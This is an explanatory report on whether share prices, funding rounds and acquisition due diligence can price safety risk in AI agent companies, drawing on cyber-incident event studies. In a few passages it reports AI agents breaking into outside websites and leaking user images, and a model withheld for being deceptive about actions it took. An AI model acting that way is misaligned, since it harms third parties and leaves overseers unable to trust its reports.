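# Can financial markets and acquisition due diligence price safety risk in AI agent companies?

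## What it means to price safety risk

Pricing safety risk means putting a figure on the harm that a company's products may cause, and paying less for the company because of it. Buyers of oil producers do this for spills, and buyers of drug makers do it for side effects. Buyers of AI agent companies face the same problem, but have far less history on which to base an estimate.

An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks with limited human supervision. For example, an agent can open a billing system and issue a refund, whereas a chatbot can explain how to get one. An AI agent company is a company whose value comes largely from building or selling agents. These companies include developers of the underlying models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and smaller firms that rent a model and build a product on it, such as a bookkeeping agent. All of them carry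 safety risk, which is the chance that the company's AI system harms customers, third parties or the company itself through error, attack, misuse or unauthorised action.

An investor who underestimates that risk overpays. Some writers on AI governance hope that a correct price would also encourage developers to take care. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) argue in *AI Governance through Markets* that insurance, auditing, procurement rules and investors' checks could provide that incentive, though they do not claim that market forces alone can protect society. Most of the evidence on whether markets price this kind of risk comes from cybersecurity, where listed companies have been reporting data breaches for about twenty years.

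### How harm becomes a cost

In an ordinary data breach, an intruder gets into a company's systems and copies its records. The company and the people whose records it held are both victims, and the amount of data it stored roughly limits the damage. Agent companies can suffer these breaches too.

Harm done by an agent is different because the company's own product causes it. *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (Kobie, 2026) reports that by late September 2026 OpenAI had admitted that its agents had breached an Australian health care statistics site and several American government websites, including that of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share markets. The agents had also leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users. These incidents were in addition to the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apart from the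 ChatGPT users, the victims were outsiders who need not have been OpenAI customers. An agent with the right permissions can also send money, delete files or write to strangers, so the harm can go well beyond lost data. Because thousands of customers may use the same model, one fault can show up in many places at once.

Harm of either kind costs the company money when customers leave, engineers spend months on repairs, victims sue, or regulators impose fines. Contracts can make the company bear the loss even sooner. For example, Tomei and colleagues note that some AI providers have kept up their sales by offering unlimited indemnities, which are promises to cover a customer's losses.

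A company may also have to withdraw a product or never sell it. In September 2026, OpenAI chose not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, an agent model, because of safety concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). Kobie reports that the model was more deceptive than earlier versions and did not tell people about actions it had or had not taken. OpenAI had paid to train the model and gave up whatever revenue it would have earned.

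Fixing a safety problem in an agent may cost more than fixing a security hole in a database. Closing a security hole seldom makes the product worse. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within the scope of its task and avoiding "laziness", where the model gives up when it meets an obstacle. If that trade-off holds, a safer agent may be less useful for a time, and the company may lose sales in addition to paying engineers for the repair.

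### Expected loss and risk premium

Suppose a company faces a 2% chance each year of a $500 million loss. Its expected loss is 2% of $500 million, or $10 million a year. On average, the company loses nothing in 49 years out of 50 and $500 million in the other, which averages to $10 million a year over a long enough run. A careful buyer subtracts that $10 million from the yearly profit before working out what the company is worth.

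To calculate a price, suppose also that the company would earn $100 million a year forever if nothing went wrong, and that investors want a 10% yearly return. Without the risk, they would pay $1 billion for the company, since $100 million is 10% of that. With the risk, expected profit falls to $90 million a year and the price falls to $900 million.

Investors may also demand a risk premium, which is the extra expected return they require for holding an asset exposed to a given risk. If the uncertainty raises the return they require from 10% to 11%, the price drops again, to about $818 million. Of the total discount of $182 million, $100 million covers the expected loss and $82 million compensates investors for bearing the uncertainty.

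Tomei and colleagues write the same idea as a formula for the risk-adjusted value of an AI investment:

RAV = E(X) − λ · σ(X)

E(X) is the average financial result across all possible outcomes. The standard deviation, σ(X), measures how widely the outcomes spread around that average, and λ is how much an investor dislikes that spread. For the 2% risk taken alone, σ is $70 million, seven times the expected loss. An investor with a λ of only 0.1 would subtract a further $7 million a year.

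That formula suits someone with most of their money in one company, such as a founder, or a firm making an acquisition that is large for its size. Most shareholders can diversify, which means spreading their money over many companies. Suppose an investor owns one hundredth of each of 100 companies, all with the same 2% risk. The expected loss is still $10 million a year, but if the accidents are independent, the standard deviation falls from $70 million to $7 million. Diversifying costs almost nothing, so an investor who insisted on a premium for bearing the uncertainty it removes would be outbid by one who did not. Competition should therefore push that premium towards zero. The expected loss stays in the price because owning more companies does not reduce it.

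Finance researchers often use "priced" only for risks that earn a premium. A risk that earns no premium can still lower a company's price by a large sum, as with the $100 million above.

The argument for a zero premium also depends on the accidents being unrelated. If every pair of companies' losses has a correlation of ρ (0 for unrelated losses, 1 for losses that always come together), the standard deviation for a portfolio of N companies is

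$70 million × √(1/N + (1 − 1/N) · ρ)

With 100 companies and a ρ of 0.3, that comes to about $39 million, and adding more companies cannot bring it below $38 million. Breaches at a retailer and a hospital usually have little in common, but agent companies often build on the same few models. Tomei and colleagues warn that such shared components could cause failures in several industries at once. This is a reason to expect a premium on agent risk even where ordinary breach risk earns none. The size of that premium is hard to estimate because it depends on how the losses move with everything else investors own, and there is little data yet to measure that.

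### Four conditions for pricing

The arithmetic took the 2% and the $500 million as given. In practice somebody has to find those numbers, and has to have a reason to care about them. A price for safety risk can form only if four conditions hold:

1. The loss reaches the company.
2. Someone outside the company can observe the risk.
3. Its size can be estimated.
4. Investors or buyers can act on the estimate.

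Each is open to doubt for agent companies, and the later sections test them.

A loss that falls on people outside the company and its contracts is an externality, and shareholders have no financial reason to subtract it. If an agent breaks into a public website and the site's owner pays for the cleanup, the developer's profit is unchanged unless a court, a regulator or an angry customer changes it. Tomei and colleagues point out that E(X) in the formula above is the investor's private return, which excludes externalities unless the analyst adds them. Shareholders also don't bear all of the largest losses, because limited liability stops them from losing more than they invested.

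Developers nearly always know more about the risk than investors do. The public learned that GPT-6.1 Astra had failed OpenAI's own standard because OpenAI announced it. If a model conceals what it has done, even the developer may have an incomplete record. Outside inspection could narrow the gap between what developers and investors know. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving independent evaluators permanent access like that of employees, as Ma reported in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (2026). This would help investors only to the extent that the evaluators publish their findings.

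The size of the risk is hard to estimate even with honest records. A company with a 2% yearly chance of disaster has an 82% chance of getting through ten years without one, so a clean decade is weak evidence of safety, and hardly any agent company has been in its present business that long. Small errors in the probability also change the expected loss substantially. In the example, it is $2.5 million a year at 0.5% and $25 million at 5%. Insurers estimate the risk of rare events by counting them across many similar policyholders over many years, but each new agent model may behave differently from the last, so old counts are a poor guide. Tomei and colleagues add that it is hard to see how many AI systems work internally and that courts have yet to settle who pays for the damage.

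To act on an estimate, an investor or acquirer must be both willing and able to sell the shares, bet against them, bid less or abandon the deal. In a period of hype, according to Tomei and colleagues, investors behave as if λ were low, and firms tend to underestimate how widely the outcomes could vary. An investor who estimates the danger accurately can still buy if missing the boom seems worse.

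### Where a price can form

Agent companies are priced in the stock market, share offerings, private funding rounds and acquisitions. These differ in who sets the price, how much information the price-setters can get, and how often the price changes.

Listed shares change price all day, and anyone with a brokerage account can respond to news within seconds. Traders work mainly from public information. Among the leading developers, Anthropic has traded on the Nasdaq since 19 November 2026, and SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, which makes the Grok models, has been listed since June. Microsoft and Google's parent, Alphabet, have been public for decades. Both sell agents alongside much larger businesses in advertising, software or cloud computing, so an agent accident that would be serious for a specialist might barely move their shares. This is partly why Anthropic's shares are of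 interest. In *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (2026), Constantin called Anthropic the first big "pure-play" AI stock, meaning one whose business is AI and little else.

In a share offering, the company and its banks collect orders from large investors and then set a single price. The investors rely heavily on the prospectus, the document in which a company must describe its business and its risks. Anthropic first proposed $70 to $78 a share and then sold at $83, raising about $81 billion. It was to raise a further $26 billion in a private sale at the same price to buyers including Alphabet, Microsoft and Nvidia. The next day the shares opened at $111.50 and fell to about $107 by midday. The offer price valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX* (Combs, 2026), and the opening price valued it at more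 than $2 trillion.

Those figures show how hard it is to find safety risk in a share price just by looking at it. On the day Anthropic sold its shares, a group of scientists signed a statement calling it "not a safe AI company", and the shares opened 34% higher the following morning. Traders may have thought the scientists were wrong, or they may have agreed but expected the profits to outweigh any losses, or somebody else to bear them. The gap between the offer price and the opening price was worth roughly $500 billion, a thousand times the $500 million loss in the example. In October the research firm New Constructs had suggested that Anthropic might be worth as little as $144 billion, less than a tenth of its value at the offer price. If the share price includes a discount for safety, the discount could fall anywhere within that wide range.

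OpenAI is still private in December 2026. In June it filed confidential paperwork for a possible listing, which investors at large cannot yet read (ABC News, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, 2026). In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out a listing in 2026 and told *Fortune* that "given everything happening with safety" it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public". He also said that the company had to be able to make decisions that were not obviously in its shareholders' interest. The listing has since moved to the first half of 2027, according to a *Financial Times* report relayed in Faisal's *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (2026).

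Until then, OpenAI's price comes from private funding rounds, in which it bargains with a small number of investors every few months. *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation* (Dina, 2026) describes investors offering a valuation of $1.2 trillion when OpenAI thought it was worth $1.5 trillion. OpenAI then sought $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, and later cut this to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion. By early December it had secured about $11 billion. Large investors in a private round can ask questions that a stock trader cannot. But outsiders who think the company is overvalued can seldom bet against it, so they stay away, and the price reflects the views of those who remain.

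Safety concerns after the summer's incidents may have contributed to OpenAI's lower target, but the reports give other reasons. Faisal mentions the valuation itself, the company's need for cash and the example of Anthropic, whose offering came in below the $2 trillion first expected. Dina's *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* (2026) mentions a general sell-off in AI shares. We can't tell from the change in price how much of it, if any, was due to safety.

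In an acquisition, one buyer purchases all of a company or a controlling share of it. The buyer can usually send engineers to inspect the software before the deal closes (technical due diligence), so it may see test results and incident records that shareholders never see. It can also ask for protection in the contract as well as a lower price. However, the buyer takes on the agents, their customers and the consequences of anything the agents have already done. If it has misjudged the risk, it cannot sell as quickly as a shareholder can.

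## Measuring how far shares fall after an incident

A share price reflects everything investors believe about a company, so the part due to safety is hard to isolate, but a sudden change in the price is easier to interpret. If a company admits that its agent has deleted a customer's records and its shares drop that day, the drop is a clue to how much investors expect the accident to cost. Researchers estimate this amount with an event study, which compares a share's actual return around the date of the news with the return it would normally have earned.

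### How an event study works

The researcher starts by identifying the day investors could first have heard of the incident, which may be weeks after it happened. Most studies measure the change in share price over several days, commonly from the day before the news to the day after, to include the effects of leaks and of announcements made after the market closes.

The next step is to estimate the normal return. Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali (2025), in *The Dynamics of Stock Market Responses Following the Cyber-Attacks News*, do this with 250 trading days of earlier prices, ending 50 days before the news so that the incident cannot affect the estimate. They use the three-factor model of the economists Eugene Fama and Kenneth French:

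Normal return = α + β₁ · (market return − risk-free rate) + β₂ · SMB + β₃ · HML

The risk-free rate is the return on a safe government bill. SMB is the return on small companies minus the return on large ones, and HML is the return on companies that look cheap relative to their accounting value minus the return on those that look expensive. The α and the three βs describe how the share behaved in the earlier period. The SMB and HML terms help with technology companies, whose shares often rise and fall together for reasons unrelated to any one company.

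The abnormal return is the actual return minus the normal return, and the cumulative abnormal return is the sum of the abnormal returns over the window.

In a simple example, the normal return depends only on the market. A company worth $50 billion has a market sensitivity of 1.4, meaning that its shares usually move 1.4% when the market moves 1%. Over the three days around the news of an incident, its shares fall 3.2% and the market falls 0.5%. The normal return is 1.4 × −0.5%, or −0.7%. The abnormal return is therefore −2.5%, an abnormal loss of $1.25 billion in market value.

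Attributing that $1.25 billion to the incident requires knowing how much the shares normally move. Suppose the abnormal return on a quiet day has a standard deviation of 2.5%. If daily movements are independent, the standard deviation over three days is 2.5% × √3, or about 4.3%. The measured fall is little more than half of that. If returns are normally distributed, more than a quarter of ordinary three-day periods would show a fall at least as large, so this case alone doesn't show that the incident caused the loss.

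Researchers reduce the noise by averaging across many incidents. With N independent incidents like this one, the noise in the average is 4.3% divided by √N. Dividing the average by its noise gives a t-statistic. By convention, a t-statistic above about 2 or below about -2 is statistically significant, because luck alone would produce one only about once in 20 tries. For shares this volatile, detecting an average fall of 0.8% would take about 117 incidents.

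The real noise can be larger than this calculation suggests, for two reasons. First, companies that suffer cyber incidents tend to resemble each other, so their abnormal returns move together. If the average correlation between the abnormal returns of n companies is r, the noise in their average grows by a factor of √(1 + (n − 1) · r). Even a correlation of 0.012 among 48 companies adds 25% to the noise. Second, shares swing more than usual in both directions just after an incident, so a test that estimates noise from quiet days finds significance too often.

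### What cyber incidents did to share prices

Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues, in *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, corrected for both problems. They filtered 106,248 news headlines down to 167 incidents at 73 North American companies between 2012 and 2022. The companies' shares fell an average of 0.89% over three days, unadjusted for the market, and 0.74% relative to the three-factor model. The second figure is close to the 0.768% that Kamiya and four co-authors reported in 2021 using the same kind of benchmark.

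The corrections removed most of the statistical support for a fall. For the 126 incidents with the most complete price records, the average fall was 0.84%, with an ordinary t-statistic of −2.58. Allowing for shared noise changed the t-statistic to −2.10, which is still significant, but also allowing for the extra volatility after an incident changed it to −1.23, which is not. The best estimate remains a fall of about 0.8%. Taken at face value, the corrected t-statistic implies a standard error of roughly 0.7 percentage points, so the true average could be a fall of 2% or a small rise.

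Maréchal and colleagues then looked for types of incident that did more damage. Shares fell 1.3% after data breaches, while ransomware, in which attackers lock a company's files and demand payment, had no clear effect. The 1.3% figure calls for caution because it was the only significant result among 11 types of incident, and at the 10% level used for their main estimate, about one type in 11 would pass by luck. They also do not report the two corrections for this figure. An earlier study by Campbell and three co-authors (2003) supports the result, having found that only breaches of confidential data hurt shares.

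The paper's estimate for health companies, a fall of 5.2%, is much weaker evidence. It rests on about ten incidents and isn't statistically significant in the main table. The second estimation method gives a rise of 1.4%, and the damage appears in a separate term for health companies that suffered data breaches. An acquirer of a medical agent company has reason to worry about breaches of patient records, but the 5.2% figure is too uncertain to use in a valuation.

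Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali studied a much larger sample of 776 news reports of cyber-attacks on US-listed companies over the same years. They found that shares fell much less, by 0.15% on the day and 0.30% over three days. Both falls were statistically significant by the ordinary test.

Tosun (2021) used stricter selection criteria in *Cyber-attacks and Stock Market Activity*. Of 267 attacks between 2004 and 2019, he kept only the 58 that were deliberate, officially confirmed and the first to come to light at that company. He matched each victim with one or two companies of similar size and profitability in the same industry. The victims' shares did 0.88 percentage points worse than those of their peers on the day after the announcement. Trading volume had jumped on the day of the announcement, and most of the pressure came from sellers.

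Two further studies use Form 8-K, the filing in which US companies report major events, including, since late 2023, cyber incidents significant to investors. Block (2025), in *Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incidents*, examined 54 of these filings. Ostertág and Stanek, in *Impact of cybersecurity incidents on stock prices*, examined 48 and compared each share with a fund that tracks its sector. Both studies found that shares fell by about 3% on average.

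| Study | Sample | Period measured | Compared with | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maréchal and colleagues | 167 incidents | Three days | Three-factor model | −0.74% |
| Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali | 776 news reports | Three days | Three-factor model | −0.30% |
| Tosun | 58 first-time breaches | The day after the news | Matched companies | −0.88% |
| Block | 54 Form 8-K filings | Day before filing to five trading days after | Nothing | −3.07% |
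| Ostertág and Stanek | 48 Form 8-K filings | Five days after filing | Sector funds | −3.12% |

### Why the estimates differ

The choice of benchmark explains little of the gap. Block did not adjust for market movements, but Ostertág and Stanek got almost the same result when they adjusted for sector funds (−3.12%) as when they did not (−3.09%). Their agreement with Block is not independent confirmation, because the two studies draw on many of the same filings.

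A few extreme cases also pull the average down. Four of the 48 filings in Ostertág and Stanek's data came from industrial companies, whose shares fell 21% on average within five days. The average fall for the other 44 was about 1.4%. Ostertág and Stanek warn about outliers such as Meta Materials, whose shares fell nearly 62% on the eighth day after its filing for reasons not directly linked to the incident. Meta Materials and another company in the sample, iLearningEngines, went bankrupt soon afterwards. A company already in trouble may have an incident because it has stopped paying for security, or the two may coincide by chance, and an average does not show which happened.

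Some incidents may also be counted more than once. Block treats Key Tronic, an electronics manufacturer, as having had three incidents. In Ostertág and Stanek's list, the file names of all three Key Tronic filings include the date 6 May 2024, which suggests one incident and two updates.

Company size probably matters most. Maréchal and colleagues left out companies worth less than $300 million, and the average company in Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali's sample was worth $206 billion, while the Form 8-K samples include very small companies. Block found that shares of companies worth less than $2 billion fell 7.49% on average, while those of larger companies rose 0.43%. The true gap may be narrower, because he appears to have sorted companies by their value when he collected the data, in some cases more than a year after the filing. A company that collapsed after its incident would then count as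 small partly because it had collapsed. Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali also found that smaller companies fared worse, but by less. When prominent outlets covered an attack, shares fell 0.79% in the smaller half of their companies and 0.06% in the larger half.

That difference undermines the most quotable number in their paper, an average loss of $309 million on the day of the news. They multiplied the average fall of 0.15% by the average company value of $206 billion. But shares in the very large companies that raise the average value hardly fell, so the typical loss must have been far smaller. Maréchal and colleagues, who calculated the dollar loss for each incident, put the median at $123 million.

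Shares also fell more after a company's first attack (0.79%) than after later ones (0.14%) in Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali's data. Three-quarters of their reports concerned repeat victims, which helps to explain why their overall average is so low and why Tosun, who kept only first breaches, found a larger effect. The evidence on severity is thin. The 18 most serious attacks brought a larger fall than the rest on the day (0.50% against 0.14%) but a smaller one over three days (0.23% against 0.30%).

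They also found that shares of companies with above-median data privacy scores fell about 1.5 percentage points more than the others. They suggest that investors feel let down when a company with a good reputation has an incident. Investors may also have expected trouble at the lower-scoring companies and already paid less for their shares. Either way, a developer that markets itself as safe could lose more from its first serious accident than a rival with a worse reputation.

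Despite their faults, the small-company results are the most relevant of these for valuing an agent company, because many agent companies are young and depend on a single product. The average fall of less than 1% across retailers, banks and large technology companies probably underestimates how far an agent company's shares would fall.

### Whether the losses last

An investor who plans to hold the shares for years needs to know whether the price recovers. In Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali's data, shares fell 0.36% over five days, 0.39% over 11 days and 0.19% over 21 days, but none of these falls was statistically significant at the usual threshold. Maréchal and colleagues found that abnormal returns settled near zero after the first few days, so the shares stopped falling but did not recover.

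Tosun followed his 58 companies for one, three and five years and found no lasting effect on the value of their shares. This is weak evidence that the shares recovered, because noise in the share prices would hide a permanent loss of 1%. Random movements of 2.5% a day in each company's shares build up to about 40% over a year of trading, and averaging 58 companies only reduces that to about 5%. Other researchers have reported one-year losses ranging from 3.5% to 15–18%, and long-run estimates of this kind depend heavily on the choice of benchmark.

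Company accounts offer another way to check. *How do cyber attacks impact corporate balance sheets and income statements?* (Mutallimov, Etgar Itzhaki and Moore, 2026) compared the quarterly accounts of companies that had suffered 338 cyber incidents with those of similar companies that had not. Two quarters after the incident, overheads and liabilities were both about 7% higher than they would otherwise have been. The clearest fall in profits came two to three quarters after the incident. The paper cites earlier research in which companies took an average of 184 days after discovering an incident to record a loss in their books. A three-day window for measuring share prices therefore ends long before anyone, including the company's managers, knows how much the incident will cost.

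Their results also conflict with the share-price evidence on which incidents are worst. Operating profit fell significantly in the third and fourth quarters after ransomware attacks. It showed no lasting fall after data breaches, although liabilities rose by about 13% as companies borrowed and invested in repairs. Maréchal and colleagues found that share prices fell after data breaches but showed no clear change after ransomware attacks. Investors may be looking beyond four quarters to lawsuits over the stolen data, or they may be reacting to the incidents that get the most press coverage and overlooking those that disrupt operations.

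An AI agent that leaks a client's files causes something like a data breach. An agent can also interrupt a client's business, as a ransomware attack does, if it deletes a production database or customers have to switch it off for a month. If investors do underreact to interruptions, a buyer who relies on share-price studies will set aside too little money to cover them.

### When the vendor's own product fails

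In most of the incidents above, an outsider attacked a company whose main business was something else. An agent company's worst accident is more likely to be a failure of the product it sells. Cyber samples contain few such cases, and Maréchal and colleagues excluded security vendors, the companies whose cyber failures are most like product failures.

The best-known example is CrowdStrike, whose security software runs on its customers' computers. On 19 July 2024 the company sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled flights, and hospitals and banks lost access to their systems, although no attacker was involved. CrowdStrike's shares fell about 11% that day and about 13% on the next trading day, for a total fall of roughly 23%, while the broad US market ended the two days slightly higher.

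A single case is enough here. Even if CrowdStrike's shares normally moved by 3% a day, the noise over two days would be about 4.2%, and the shares fell by more than five times that.

The case resembles an agent accident in three ways. CrowdStrike's software had deep permissions on other companies' machines, as a useful agent must. Every customer received the same fault at nearly the same moment. And by crashing its customers' computers, the company cast doubt on the product they were paying for, whereas a retailer that loses card numbers can still sell shoes.

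The fall cut the company's market value by close to $20 billion. Delta Air Lines, one of the worst-hit customers, put its loss at about $500 million and sued. Shares can fall by more than an accident costs because investors also revise their estimate of the chance of another one. The company in the first section had a 2% chance each year of losing $500 million. If the accident happens and investors raise their estimate of the yearly chance to 5%, the expected loss rises from $10 million a year to $25 million. At a required return of 10%, the extra $15 million a year reduces the company's value by $150 million, on top of the loss from the accident itself.

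By early 2025 CrowdStrike's shares had passed their pre-outage price. The outage may still have cost shareholders money, since the whole market had risen in the meantime and the shares might have risen further without it. But the recovery suggests that investors had overestimated how many customers would leave. Replacing security software on thousands of computers is slow and expensive, whereas customers who can switch AI agents by changing a few lines of code may leave sooner.

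CrowdStrike's shares fell about seven times as much as the average in the two Form 8-K studies, and by a larger multiple of the averages in the other studies. This shows that a failure of a vendor's own product can lower its share price far more than an ordinary cyber incident does, but one outage is not enough to estimate the percentage fall for other companies.

### Studies of AI incidents

Research on share reactions to AI failures is only beginning. Durongkadej, Hu and Wang's *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) reports an average short-term loss of 21.04% for five US companies and a three-day loss of 0.13% across the financial industry.

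The 21% is not a believable estimate of what an AI incident does to a bank. It is about as much as CrowdStrike lost after one of the largest computer outages in history. With only five companies, one very large fall can produce the whole result. If one company fell 90% for any reason and the other four fell 4% each, the average would be −21.2%. Durongkadej and colleagues also found that companies with AI incidents had a higher risk of bankruptcy and weaker cash flow than those without, so some may already have been in difficulty. The 0.13% looks more sensible but is also hard to use, because the shares of a whole industry can easily move that much in three days.

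*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) reports a finding by Jiang, Neyland, Wang and Zhang that share prices react less to an AI incident when the company had already disclosed the risk. The finding was published in the business-school magazine *EFMD Global Focus* in 2026. It fits the evidence on repeat cyber-attacks, where shares also fell less once investors knew what to expect.

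Investors may have read the warning and already paid less for the shares, which would explain the smaller fall. This explanation works for common incidents but not for rare ones. If investors think there is a 60% chance of a $500 million loss this year, they will already have subtracted $300 million from the company's value, and the accident takes off only the remaining $200 million. If they think the chance is 2%, they will have subtracted $10 million, and the accident still takes off $490 million. Disclosing a risk could therefore soften the reaction to a chatbot's routine errors, but hardly the reaction to a disaster. Another possible explanation is that the companies that write most about AI risk are large ones with many other businesses, whose shares would have moved less anyway.

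Event studies also become less reliable when one company's news changes the value of others. In *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026), the economics consultancy Brattle warns that news of a new AI capability can shift expectations about related industries, and sometimes the whole market, as easily as news of a failure can. Brattle is writing about lawsuits in which shareholders use event studies to work out how much a company's misleading statements cost them.

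Suppose the $50 billion company with a market sensitivity of 1.4 has an agent that causes an accident so alarming that the company's shares fall 5% and the whole market falls 1%, entirely because of the accident. The standard method treats 1.4 percentage points of the company's fall as normal and gives an abnormal return of −3.6%. The true effect was −5%, plus the losses at every other company. Tosun's method, which compares the company with similar ones, would also understate the effect if rivals used the same underlying model and their shares fell too. It would overstate the effect if customers moved to rivals and the rivals' shares rose.

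This is a minor problem for ordinary data breaches, because a breach at one hotel chain reveals little about other chains, but it could be a major one for AI agents. The event study will miss the most when an accident reveals a fault common to many products, and those accidents matter most for valuing the industry.

### OpenAI's incidents in 2026

The most serious agent incidents so far have happened at a company with no share price. Allmendinger and colleagues collected 9,001 AI incidents from public databases and found that 6,771 of them, about three-quarters, involved no company registered with the SEC, so those incidents have no US-listed share to measure. OpenAI was linked to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet.

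Two of OpenAI's incidents would have made good event studies. In July 2026, agents running on its test models broke into Hugging Face, and a month earlier the Australian health statistics site was breached. *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI later halted tool-use training for its most capable models. That may cost a company that sells agents more than any claim from Hugging Face, because tool use makes a model an agent.

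The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra came next. OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October and use it in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding agent. It was built to take on harder tasks with less human help. *The Wall Street Journal* first reported the cancellation on Monday 28 September, and OpenAI later confirmed it.

If OpenAI were listed, 28 September would be the event date, but the return around that date would be hard to interpret. Investors would have learned that a product was not coming, that OpenAI was finding it difficult to keep its models within their instructions, and that it was willing to give up sales for that reason. The first two would push the price down, but the third might push it up if investors had feared that the company would release the model regardless. An event study would measure only the combined effect. The return could also reflect calls that same month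 from Sam Altman and Dario Amodei for the whole industry to slow down.

An analyst might look instead at listed companies that own part of OpenAI or sell to it, but the effect on their shares would usually be too small to see. Suppose a company worth $3 trillion owns a quarter of a private developer worth $1.25 trillion, and an incident cuts the developer's value by 5%. The developer loses $62.5 billion, and the owner's share of the loss is about $15.6 billion, or 0.5% of the owner's value. If the owner's shares normally move 1.5% a day, the noise over three days is 2.6%, five times the effect. An incident would have to cut the developer's value by about half to stand out clearly in the owner's shares. Smaller suppliers that depend on the developer for most of their sales would make better test cases, though their shares also react to doubts about whether the developer can pay its bills.

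Anthropic's listing will let researchers directly measure how an incident affects a large developer's shares, but only once the shares have traded for long enough. Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali's method needs 300 trading days of prices before an incident, which Anthropic will not have until early 2028. Tosun's shortest version uses three months of prices ending 30 days before the news, so it would work from about spring 2027. Its estimate of the normal return would then depend heavily on the first months after the offering, when investors' valuations of the company still differed by hundreds of billions of dollars.

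## Testing whether the risk is priced before anything goes wrong

In the larger studies, shares fell by less than 1% on average after a cyber incident. Investors may have expected the incidents to cost little, or they may have ignored the risk altogether. Or they may already have paid less for companies that seemed likely to have an incident, so the price fell only by the part of the loss they hadn't already priced in. An event study can't distinguish between these explanations because it measures how much the price changed, not whether it was already low before the incident.

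Researchers therefore study companies before anything has gone wrong. They sort companies by how exposed they seem to be and compare their later returns, or they look at what traders pay to insure the shares against a crash.

### What returns and option prices can reveal

Comparing returns works because an investor who pays less for the same profits earns a higher return. Take again the company that earns $100 million a year but has a 2% chance each year of losing $500 million. An identical company without that risk would sell for $1 billion and return 10% a year. The return on the risky company depends on how investors treated the risk when they set the price:

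| How investors treat the risk | Price | Average yearly return | Return in a year without an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | $1,000 million | 9% | 10% |
| Subtract the expected loss | $900 million | 10% | 11.1% |
| Subtract the expected loss and demand a premium | $818 million | 11% | 12.2% |

If exposed companies return more than safe ones over a long period, investors are probably demanding a risk premium. If both groups return the same, investors may have subtracted the whole expected loss from the price and demanded nothing extra, so a study that finds no premium doesn't show that investors ignored the risk.

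Returns from a period without accidents can also look as if they include a risk premium. The exposed company returns 11.1% in those years even if investors have subtracted only the expected loss. This matters little in a large sample when accidents are independent, because some companies will have them, but it is a bigger problem for a disaster that would hit many companies at once, because even a decade of data may not include one.

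Researchers can test this sooner with option prices. A put option gives its owner the right to sell a share at a fixed price until a set date. If the share trades at $100, a put at $70 pays only if the share falls below $70, so it insures against a crash. A put at $95 also pays after an ordinary fall. Researchers convert each put's price into the volatility that would justify it, called the implied volatility, and compare the two. When the implied volatility of the $70 put rises relative to that of the $95 put, traders have become more worried about a sudden large loss. They may think a crash is more likely, or they may want more compensation for the same chance of one, and option prices alone do not show which.

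### The premium on cyber risk

In *Cybersecurity Risk*, Florackis, Louca and colleagues (2023) measured companies' exposure to cyber risk using the risk factors section of their annual reports, which lists what could hurt an investment. They reasoned that companies facing similar threats describe them in similar words, so they compared what each company wrote about cyber risk with what recently hacked companies had written.

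For each company they counted how often each of 3,210 word stems appeared in its passages on cyber risk. If *a* is one company's list of counts and *b* is a hacked company's list, the similarity between them is

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Similarity is 0 when the two companies share no words and 1 when they use the same words in the same proportions. A company's exposure score is its average similarity to the companies that hackers had attacked in the previous year. The drugstore group Walgreens Boots Alliance, which acknowledged threats to its own data and systems, had the highest score. The timber company Weyerhaeuser, which described its security measures as adequate, had the lowest. The score also helped predict attacks, with an increase of one standard deviation associated with a 93% higher chance of being hacked.

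Between March 2008 and March 2019, shares in the companies most exposed to cyber risk returned 0.84% a month more than safe government bills, compared with 0.17% a month more for companies that did not mention cyber risk. The gap is about 8.3% a year, and it barely changed when Florackis and colleagues adjusted for the market and for company size, value, profitability and investment.

If the extra return is payment for bearing cyber risk, the exposed shares should do badly when that risk looks worse, and they did. They lagged behind other shares on days when Google searches about hackers and data breaches jumped. They also lagged in December 2020, when the software supplier SolarWinds disclosed that attackers had used its product to reach its customers. Over three days, shares in the most exposed companies returned 1.5 percentage points less than shares in the least exposed.

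Maréchal and Monnet (2026), in *Disentangling the sources of cyber risk premia*, confirmed the premium but not the SolarWinds result. They scored 7,079 companies by comparing their annual reports with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking techniques. In data running to the end of 2023, shares in companies with high scores again returned more, but they showed no clear reaction to SolarWinds. Maréchal and Monnet also split the score into four kinds of attack and concluded that investors treat cyber risk as a single risk. If investors do the same with AI agents, a developer that eliminates its most dangerous failures may see little benefit in its share price.

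The 8.3% premium is suspiciously large. The average incident costs shareholders about 0.8% of the company's value, so even a company certain to have one every year would lose less than a tenth of the premium. Investors may be worried about something much worse than the average incident, such as an attack that disables thousands of companies at once. Or the score may partly measure another trait of companies whose stocks did well in those years, since high-scoring companies were younger and spent more on research. Florackis and colleagues found the premium among both large and small companies, and they report that innovative companies do not explain it. Those results make a premium more believable, but an analyst should not take 8.3% as the price of cyber risk.

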